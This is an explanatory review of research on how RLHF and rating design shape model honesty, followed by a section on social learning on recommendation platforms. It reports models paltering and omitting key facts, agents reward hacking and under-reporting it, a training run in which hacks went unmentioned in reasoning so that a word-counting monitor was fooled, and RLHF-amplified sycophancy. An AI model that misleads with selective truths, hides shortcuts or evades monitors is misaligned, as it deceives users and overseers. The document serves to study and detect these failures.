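They also asked whether the assistant had become confused about the facts. They put each fact to it as a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its answer, p, as a measure of its internal belief. They then compared p with its explicit claim, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

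Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index of 0 means a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, and 1 means they are unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, a consistent liar also gets 0. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF weakened the assistant's commitment to reporting the truth more than its grasp of the truth. That conclusion depends on whether multiple-choice probabilities fairly measure what a model represents as true.

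### True statements that mislead

Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. An assistant palters if it recommends an investment fund by describing the fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Liang and colleagues had an AI judge flag four kinds of misleading language in the shopping conversations: paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, and weasel words, which are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say".

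They then estimated how each kind related to the value that the buyer got from the purchase, Y:

Y = β₀ + β_P × P + β_U × U + β_E × E + β_W × W + error

Each letter on the right-hand side, from P for paltering to W for weasel words, indicates whether the response contained that kind of language. Each β is the change in the buyer's outcome associated with that kind of language, with the other three held fixed.

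| Kind of language | Increase in frequency after RLHF | β before RLHF | β after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |

Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. After RLHF, paltering was much more common and was the most harmful of the four behaviors. Evaluators gave the top satisfaction score to more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses.

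The regression may overstate the harm that paltering itself does. When a product lacks the requested feature, the assistant has something to conceal, but the buyer is also worse off whatever the assistant says. The four flags in the equation don't separate these two effects, but comparing honest and paltering answers about the same product would.

In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, people also agreed on what counts as misleading only slightly more often than they would by chance. The AI judge matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. It is therefore more reliable on blatant examples than on borderline ones, which probably include much paltering.

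The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios in which AI assistants gave advice or recommended products and services, and by 4.1% on political prompts. Liang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The jump to 84.5% shows what a reward for immediate satisfaction can do in one setting and is not an estimate for current assistants.

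Like RLHF, prompting can increase paltering, and it does so without further training. When Liang and colleagues told the commercial model GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, it paltered 11.5% more. It paltered 9.7% more when the prompt gave it an institution's interests to serve alongside the user's.

### Finding what a response leaves out

Standard tests would miss much of this behavior. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive outputs and found that all test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on true but misleading statements, none as its main subject. Testing for omission requires a list of what the model should have said, in addition to the correct answer that a fabrication test needs. A developer who relies on the existing tests could see a model's honesty scores improve while it moves from false claims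 to selective ones.

Incorrect programs can also be hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect incorrect programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A similar probe had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

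Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, audit the text instead. Their system uses a language model to split everything the prompt says about a situation into single facts. It gives each fact a weight of 1 if it is background, 2 if it affects how a reader would interpret the answer, and 3 if the main conclusion depends on it. A second language model then scores the response's treatment of each fact from 0 to 1 on four questions:

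- Did the response omit the fact?
- Did it distort the fact?
- Did it change the subject to avoid the fact?
- Did it obscure the fact with vague language?

The system averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts to get the deception index. For example, an assistant might know that a fund has had strong returns (weight 3), carries high risk (weight 3) and opened in 2015 (weight 1). It reports the returns and the date accurately but omits the risk. The risk gets a 1 for omission and 0 for the other three scores, which average to 0.25, so the deception index is 3 × 0.25 / 7 = 0.11. Even a response that omitted every fact, but did nothing else wrong, would score only 0.25. The index is therefore better for ranking responses than for judging how serious one omission is.

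Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses that experts had labeled as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the auditor, DECOR ranked a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time. Asking GPT-4o directly whether a response was deceptive scored 89.9% on the same measure. In 47 longer conversations, DECOR's score fell to 65.4%.

These figures measure how well the audit detected deception in scenarios that push models to deceive, for example by pressuring a financial adviser to misrepresent risk. They don't show how often assistants omit important facts in ordinary use, or whether RLHF taught them to. Removing the question about distortion weakened the audit more than removing any other question, so much of the deception in the test probably involved false statements.

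DECOR works only if the auditor has a list of the facts available to the model. For a coding agent, the full log could provide that list, and the auditor could check whether the closing summary mentions each failed test.

In 2026 the security startup Gray Swan tested how often AI agents exploit flaws in the way a task is scored. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for several other companies' models. An agent that cheats less has less to conceal, but these rates don't show whether agents admitted cheating. If an agent cheats on 4% of tasks and admits half of those cases, a user who trusts its reports is misled on 2% of tasks.

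### When admitting a shortcut costs more than taking it

A training accident at Google shows how a penalty can suppress a model's admission of a behavior without suppressing the behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that an automated penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

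Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

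If those solution features track the number of hacks, there would have been about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would then have reported a large improvement while the problem grew.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first, although this was only one small run with one comparison.

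A model can keep the reward a shortcut earns and avoid the penalty by using the shortcut without mentioning it. Human raters create the same incentive if they mark down summaries that admit a problem and can't tell when a summary omits one. Google's case, however, involved no human ratings, and the model left the information out of its reasoning, not out of a report to a user. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, which is meant to keep the reasoning informative.

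Training can also make models more likely to admit what influenced their answers. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe an experiment in which a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, showed which answer would earn the reward, even when that answer was wrong. Models learned to pick the rewarded answer and usually defended it in their reasoning without mentioning the hint. The researchers then taught models to acknowledge when a hint had influenced them. These models still learned to follow the hints but almost always admitted it, so a monitor reading their reasoning could identify which answers not to trust.

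## How the choice of examples, questions and display changes raters' labels

Even when a model withholds no information, the instructions, answer pairs and screen layout of the rating task can skew raters' labels. Developers often choose these for convenience, without intending to steer anyone.

### Examples in the instructions

Instructions for crowdworkers usually include a few examples of good work. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions for language models that crowdworkers had written from such instructions. On average, the most common word pattern in a set of instructions appeared in 72.7% of its examples and in about 60% of the questions that workers went on to write. In a dataset about the duration of events, all three examples used the phrase "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions.

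"How long" could simply be the natural way to ask about duration. To check, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, the figures for "What is the name" were 32% and 8%. Students used both phrases even without examples, but the examples nearly doubled the use of "How long" and quadrupled the use of "What is the name".

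Models trained only on questions that fit the dominant pattern did worse on other questions. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions that fit the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50. A developer could easily overlook this weakness, because 62% of the test questions also fit the pattern.

These workers wrote questions rather than comparing answers, so the results apply most directly to the first stage of a project like InstructGPT, in which contractors wrote sample answers. When raters do compare answers, they may start to reward a lack of caveats if every "good" answer in the guidelines is short and free of them, though Parmar and colleagues did not test this. They recommend keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample. Examples would still influence workers, but not all in the same way, so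 more of the effect would average out.

### Which answers raters compare

A reward model can learn how raters value a caveat only if they see some pairs in which one answer includes it and the other omits it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes the same point about answers to a user with a false belief. Only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them can create a gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. If the model being trained nearly always agrees, random pairs of its answers will rarely include a correction, so the gap will depend on a few labels.

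The choice of pairs can also determine which answer wins when raters disagree. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A developer who collects only comparisons of A with B and B with C will fit scores that put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The reward model will then predict that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although only a third do. If the developer instead collects only comparisons of B with C and C with A, B comes first and A last. Collecting all three equally often gives a three-way tie, and the raters answer sincerely in every case.

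*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average result when people's preferences differ. It proves that RLHF's shortfall has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the comparison pairs independently from a single distribution. We can infer little about typical datasets from this worst-case result. But developers often choose pairs for a purpose, such as focusing on a recent model's weak points, and the theorem shows that for some choices of pairs, a large shortfall remains possible however many labels they collect.

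### What the screen shows and asks

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the display, the participants' training and the question. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game where each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. Everyone learned this scoring first, so the researchers could hold participants' goals fixed and observe how their labels changed.

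Even with fixed scoring, raters can judge a clip in more than one way. Suppose the goal is six moves away. In one clip, the vehicle drives three moves straight toward it and earns −3 points. In another, it drives three moves the wrong way, picks up a coin and earns −2. The second clip has the higher *partial return*, the total of the points earned within the clip. But the first vehicle can still finish with 44 points, and the second with at most 39. The second clip has a *regret* of 5, the amount by which the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible play, while the first has a regret of 0.

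An RLHF algorithm has to assume that raters use some such rule. Researchers usually look for the rule that best describes how people label, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

| Intervention | Participants (intervention / control) | Did labels move toward the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
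| Display each clip's regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach partial return, then switch to a new game | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach regret, then switch to a new game | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

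The last column shows whether policies trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible play more often than in the control group. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test, and most of the groups were very small.

The display had a clear effect even though nobody told participants to use the numbers. In ordinary RLHF, developers can't calculate these numbers because they don't know the true reward. But they can show other facts beside an answer, such as how many tests it passed, and this experiment suggests that raters will use them without being asked.

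Rewording the question took less effort, but its effect was less predictable. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to consider both the points earned and the vehicle's prospects at the end of the clip. The labels moved significantly toward regret instead, with no significant shift toward the intended rule.

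### Training or distortion

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their interventions as changing how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Whether this helps depends on how the algorithm interprets the labels. Suppose a rater judges clips by the quality of the decision, and so prefers a clip of someone declining a lottery ticket to one of someone buying a ticket and winning. An algorithm that interprets this label as based on regret will correctly learn that the ticket was a bad bet, but one that interprets it as based on partial return will infer that the rater dislikes winning.

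Participants who learned to judge by partial return, the rule the algorithm assumed, followed that rule more closely, but their labels produced a worse reward. The researchers think this is because partial-return labels did not fully determine the true reward. A developer who measured only how well the labels fit the assumed rule would have considered the intervention a success.

An intervention is best described as training if it helps raters express what they value in a form the algorithm can interpret correctly. It is distortion if it leads them to prefer an answer for reasons they would reject if they understood them. Showing the complete test results for two programs would normally be training, but showing only the tests the developer happened to run could be distortion, because raters prone to selection neglect may treat them as a fair sample. In the driving game, the researchers could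 check the learned reward against the true one. With chatbot answers, the nearest substitute is to collect labels with and without the display and compare both sets with the judgments of experts who had time to check everything.

### Choosing whose labels to keep

After collecting labels, developers decide which ones to trust. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, this decision changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness. The harm ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US annotators scored English prompts from 0 to 100. The annotators rated users' requests rather than a model's answers, so the result applies only indirectly to RLHF comparisons.

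Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm and measured the variance of each rater's scores within each group. They divided this variance by the average variance of random groups of the same size drawn from that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts about similar harms. Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the others.

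The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Drawing from the more consistent half of raters instead of all of them changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing only the less consistent half changes about 11% of verdicts.

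The measure may also give careful raters lower consistency scores, because prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity. Other things being equal, a rater who gives a mild prompt 20 and a grave one 90 will look less consistent than a rater who gives both 90. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Repeated items give clearer evidence of inconsistency. In another dataset, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Wording also had large effects. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to much the same request in different technical language. On pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

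Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check raters' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Repetition won't reveal every problem, though. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will look consistent. No one has yet tested whether filtering raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

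Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose also auditing raters' working conditions. They hypothesize that people under prolonged distress come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Testing this directly would require developers' records of what each rater saw, how long they worked and how their choices changed over time. Most public evidence of such distress concerns content moderators, who may or may not also compare chatbot answers.

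Outsiders could look for traces of raters' distress in a model's output. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit using 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure, for example, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives before suggesting help. They have not yet reported results. They acknowledge that even a clear pattern would not show that raters' distress caused it, because differences in training data or design could produce the same pattern.

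Testing the reward model on new labels from the same workforce would not reveal a shared bias of this kind, because a model that had learned the bias would predict those labels well.

### Raters who missed a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), raters usually did not notice when their choices were swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For some pairs, a new page then displayed the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per person, the page instead displayed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

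One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Participants who missed a swap did not always adopt the other answer. In 34.5% of cases, their explanation fit their original choice better than the swapped answer. It fit the swapped answer in 21% of cases, and in another 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. Some participants may also have suspected a mistake without mentioning it.

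The experiment shows that people monitor their own judgments weakly when they compare unfamiliar text. The 91% is not an estimate of how often ordinary labels are wrong, because the experimenter altered what participants saw after they had chosen. Normal rating software doesn't do this, and it often keeps both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to catch. The experiment also doesn't measure how far an instruction, a display or an omission would shift people's labels.

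Wu also tested fifteen AI judges on 200 pairs each. After a judge had chosen an answer and given its reasons, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to explain why. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. The judges had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice was still in the conversation.

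Some judges did worse when the earlier message contained a choice without written reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other judges also became significantly worse, but six stayed almost perfect.

When the experimenter correctly restated a judge's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge switched in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error affected the test of the other two. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models have since replaced many of them. A developer can also avoid this weakness by recording a judge's first choice without challenging it.

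### How wrong labels affect a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu measured each model's margin, the average difference between its scores for the human-preferred answer and the other answer. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halved the larger model's.

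Accuracy fell much more slowly. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a score difference of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed at random, the share for A falls to

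0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163 = 0.77

The score difference then falls to ln(0.77 / 0.23), or about 1.21, 55% of its former size. But A still scores higher, so a measure that counts only which answer wins does not change.

A smaller margin might do little harm if random errors shrank every score difference by the same proportion. The ranking of answers would stay the same, and the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. But in Wu's experiment, some rankings changed. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed, about 20%.

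The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu infers that errors on close calls are especially harmful. AI judges were also more likely to accept a false attribution when their first choice had disagreed with the human label, and Wu treats such disagreement as a sign of a weak preference. The human experiment does not show whether people miss more swaps on close calls.

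The reward model's own scores did not reveal the problem. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had a reward model pick the best of the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, the winning answer's score rose even when the reward model had been trained with half of its labels reversed, which amounts to random labels. When Wu rescored those answers with the model trained on the original labels, they were no better than randomly chosen ones.

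A developer could detect such damage by comparing several reward models with others trained on data known to be clean, but few developers have such data. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data manually. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

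### How training enlarges a shared bias

Randomly reversed labels don't favor any particular kind of answer, but training can amplify a bias that raters share, as the earlier example of an omitted fact showed. The best-studied of these biases is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

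*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains what training does with such a preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. RLHF multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is again the penalty strength, and then rescales the results. Let m₁ be the average of these multipliers over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

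p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The score difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. If correcting answers score 0, agreeing ones score 0.20, and λ = 0.1, then m₀ = 1 and m₁ = e² ≈ 7.4. A model that started out agreeing 20% of the time changes by

0.2 × 0.8 × 6.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8) = 0.45

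The model now agrees 65% of the time. Raters leaned toward agreement by only five points, but the model's agreement rate rose by 45 points. With a stronger penalty of λ = 1, the model would agree 23% of the time.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model, because the formula contains p × (1 − p). This term is small when the model already gives the facts a high probability, so training amplifies agreement less. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same labels and the weaker penalty would raise this to 7%.

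Comparing average scores can hide the risk that training will make a model agree more often. Suppose correcting answers always score 0.1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are so charming that they score 1, for an average of 0.05. Gentle training (λ = 1) slightly reduces agreement, from 20% to 19.7%. Stronger training (λ = 0.1) makes the few charming answers so much more likely that the model agrees 99% of the time. A developer who tested only gentle training would conclude that the reward favored correction.

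The paper also tested public reward models on factual questions, using prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment didn't trace the scores back to particular human labels, so it supports the explanation of how the bias is amplified better than the explanation of where it came from.

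The developer's choice of raters may affect the size of the initial bias. Raters can prefer agreement because they share a user's misconceptions, and this is most likely when the rater is the user. The paper therefore conjectures that training on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' labels. Nobody has tested this directly.

One proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀. In the first example, this is 0.1 × ln 7.4 = 0.2, which equals the advantage that the biased labels created. This penalty brings agreement back to 20%, but it can't correct the mistakes the starting model already made.

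The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. A detector of explicit endorsement would miss an answer that mentions only the facts that fit the false belief, and training against that detector could teach the model to agree by leaving out contrary facts.

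## What recommendation platforms show, and what their users then learn

On a live platform, people choose which restaurant, movie or AI model to try, and they usually look at earlier users' ratings first. Each choice leads to a new rating, so what the platform shows now affects the ratings it collects later. Economists call this process social learning. It can go wrong even if the platform shows every rating and every user is honest.

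### How one bad rating can last forever

Suppose everyone knows that an established option succeeds 50% of the time, but nobody yet knows that a new option succeeds 70% of the time. Users see all past ratings and pick the option with the higher success rate so far. The first user tries the new option out of curiosity. It has a 30% chance of failing, and if it does, its displayed success rate is 0%. Later users then have no reason to try it, so the rating never changes.

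Even if the new option succeeds at first, users abandon it if its failures ever outnumber its successes, for instance after one success and two failures. Including these cases, the chance that users eventually drop the better option is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%.

When a bad option has a lucky start, by contrast, users keep trying it and its rating falls. Across many new options, the displayed success rates are therefore too low on average. In earlier examples, selective presenters inflated ratings by hiding failures. Here, users' choices about what to try lower the ratings, even though nobody hides anything.

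Each user is acting sensibly. Trying a poorly rated option (exploration) is risky for that user and mostly benefits the people who come later. Picking whatever looks best so far (exploitation) is safer. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that the resulting failure is general. In their model, two options start with N ratings each. If their true success rates differ by less than about 1/√N, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least on the order of 1/√N. Starting with 100 times as many ratings lowers this minimum only tenfold. Pessimistic users do no better, but a small share of optimists, who assume that little-tried options may be better than their ratings suggest, can greatly reduce the losses.

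The standard measure of these losses is regret, the total reward users miss because not everyone chooses the best option. With full disclosure, regret grows in proportion to the number of users, so the average loss per user never disappears. In the example, the average loss is about 0.43 × 0.20, or nearly nine lost successes per 100 users.

People who make several choices have some reason to explore for their own benefit. Someone making an image with an AI system, for example, might try several prompts and keep the best result. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) finds that this incentive doesn't ensure enough exploration. If each choice carries a small penalty, regret still grows in proportion to the number of users, whatever fixed number of choices each one makes. One exception is a simpler setting in which each option always gives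 the same result and a user cares only about the better of two tries. The first user then tries both options, and everyone learns which is better. Earlier work also found that full disclosure can succeed when users' circumstances differ enough for each option to keep attracting some of them.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large preregistered experiment in which ratings steered people to the better product when everyone agreed on what was better, but did not help when tastes differed.

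### Recommending without saying why

A platform can encourage exploration by telling users less. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) gives an example with two options. Option 1's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and option 2's anything from −5 to 5, so their expected payoffs are 2 and 0. Each option gives every user the same payoff, so one try reveals it.

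If the platform shows all past payoffs, the first user picks option 1. The second user tries option 2 only if option 1 paid less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise every later user also picks option 1, even though option 2 might be better.

Now suppose the platform keeps option 1's payoff secret and recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1 paid 1 or less. From that recommendation, the user can infer only that option 1 paid between −1 and 1. The average over that range is 0, the same as option 2's, so the user has no reason to refuse. The chance that the second user tries option 2 doubles to one in three.

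The third user will accept a larger risk. The platform recommends option 2 to this user if the second user tried it and found it better, or if nobody has tried it and option 1's reward was between 1 and some limit i. The user can't tell these two cases apart, so the expected gain in the first must be at least as large as the expected loss in the second. The gain is 0.422 and the loss is (i² − 1) / 12, so the limit is 2.46. The paper's appendix reports 3.23, but that calculation gives the first case too much weight by including times when the second user found option 2 worse, when the platform would not recommend it.

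Repeating the corrected calculation raises the limit to 3.57 for the fourth user and 4.45 for the fifth. The sixth user will explore regardless of option 1's payoff. From then on, the platform can recommend the better option to everyone, for an average payoff of 2.60, compared with 2.25 for later users under full disclosure.

Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of users have to explore, however many come later. Their method mixes cases in which the advice is good for the receiver with cases in which it isn't, as the prosecutor's investigation does in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion. The method fails if option 1's reward can never be lower than option 2's average reward, since users would then know that the first person to try option 2 is always worse off for it. The paper's real-world example is the navigation app Waze, whose president said that it sometimes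 sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study products that nobody would try without encouragement. Suppose 40 of 100 new movies are good. A good movie is worth twice what users give up to watch any movie, and a bad one is worth nothing, so without more information nobody watches any of them. The platform identifies four of the good movies through its own research and recommends these to everyone. It also recommends each of the other 96 to a randomly chosen sixth of its users.

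A typical user gets 20 recommendations. Four are movies that the platform knows are good, and 16 are untested movies, six of which are good. Half of the recommended movies are therefore good, which is just enough to make watching worthwhile. If the platform recommended untested movies any more widely, users would ignore all its recommendations.

In Che and Hörner's full model, the platform can recommend the product only sparingly at first. Users know that just after a release the platform has probably learned nothing yet, so a recommendation isn't credible. The platform can recommend the product more widely over time, but it stops if good news takes too long to arrive. A platform with no research of its own, and no fans willing to try anything, can't start recommending at all. Public recommendations are less effective, because recommending the product to only some users would reveal that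 the platform had no good news about it. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, adds that full transparency may be best if the platform doesn't know how much its users give up to try the product.

Both schemes require users to know the platform's rule, trust the platform to follow it, and use Bayes' rule to work out what a recommendation implies. Many of Enke's subjects ignored hidden evidence even after passing a quiz on how the computer selected evidence. Users who accept every recommendation don't need careful persuasion, but a less benevolent platform could exploit them. Both papers assume that the platform wants the best for its users overall. Che and Hörner argue that this assumption is reasonable for services funded by subscriptions, but less so for those that earn advertising revenue from each play.

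Reviewers may also hold back information for the benefit of later users. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025) shows that such reviewers do best to report extreme experiences accurately and be vague about moderate ones, so that a mildly bad review doesn't end exploration too soon.

### Choosing which ratings to show before they exist

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018; last revised March 2026) proposes a scheme that requires less of users. The platform shows each user some of the real ratings, and decides whose ratings each user will see before anyone arrives. The eighth user, for example, might see the ratings of the second and fifth users, whatever those turn out to be. The one restriction is that anyone who sees a user's rating must also see everything that user saw.

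This lets users take the ratings at face value. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the visible record under each hypothesis about the options' success rates, which is a product of two parts:

P(record | success rates) = Π P(choice | ratings that person saw) × Π P(rating | success rate of the chosen option)

The symbol Π means multiplying over all the people in the record. Those people didn't know the true success rates and based their choices on ratings that are also in the record, so the first part is the same under every hypothesis and cancels out. That leaves the second part, which is what a user would calculate if someone had assigned the options in advance.

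The restriction is essential. If the eighth user saw that the fifth had chosen the new option but didn't see the ratings that led to this choice, the choice would be a clue about those ratings, and the eighth user would have to guess how the fifth had reasoned.

Choosing which ratings to show after reading them has a very different effect from choosing in advance. Suppose an option is equally likely to have a success rate of 70% or 40%, and a user sees two positive ratings of it. If the platform decided in advance which two of ten ratings to show, the chance that this is the 70% option rises to 75%. If the platform read all ten and picked two positive ones, the chance is only 51%, because either option would nearly always have at least two positive ratings. In the second case, a user who assumes the ratings were chosen in advance overestimates the chance by 24 percentage points.

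*Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a platform that chooses which true attributes of each item to display so that users click, as a booking site might do with hotels. The site can easily manipulate users who judge a hotel as if the display were complete. Users who learn from past stays which displays to trust do better, and even a little learning can help significantly.

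If a platform decides which ratings to omit before knowing what they will be, a missing rating isn't a sign of bad news, so the unraveling argument doesn't apply.

### From separate groups to better learning

Fixing the selection in advance makes the ratings trustworthy but doesn't guarantee exploration. Showing everyone every past rating is also a fixed rule, and it leads to herding, in which users all settle on the same option, possibly the worse one. Immorlica and colleagues therefore divide early users into focus groups, where each user sees only the ratings from earlier members of the same group. Later users see all the ratings.

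In the running example, one group gives up on the 70% option after a single try with probability 0.3. The probability that ten separate groups all do so is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A group can also give up later, after more bad luck, which raises the chance that all ten eventually drop the option to about two in ten thousand. Bad luck in one group no longer affects the others, and the groups that keep trying the option collect the ratings that later users need.

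One surviving group may not be enough, because its ratings have to outweigh the failures from all the others. The proposed *two-level* design therefore uses far more than ten groups. With T users, it has about T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3) groups, or about 24,000 for a million users and two options. If users are willing to judge an option by a single rating, each group needs only two people, so about 5% of users take part in the first stage.

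| Design | Regret grows roughly like | For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | T | 1,000,000 |
| Two-level | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Three-level | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| Multi-level | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

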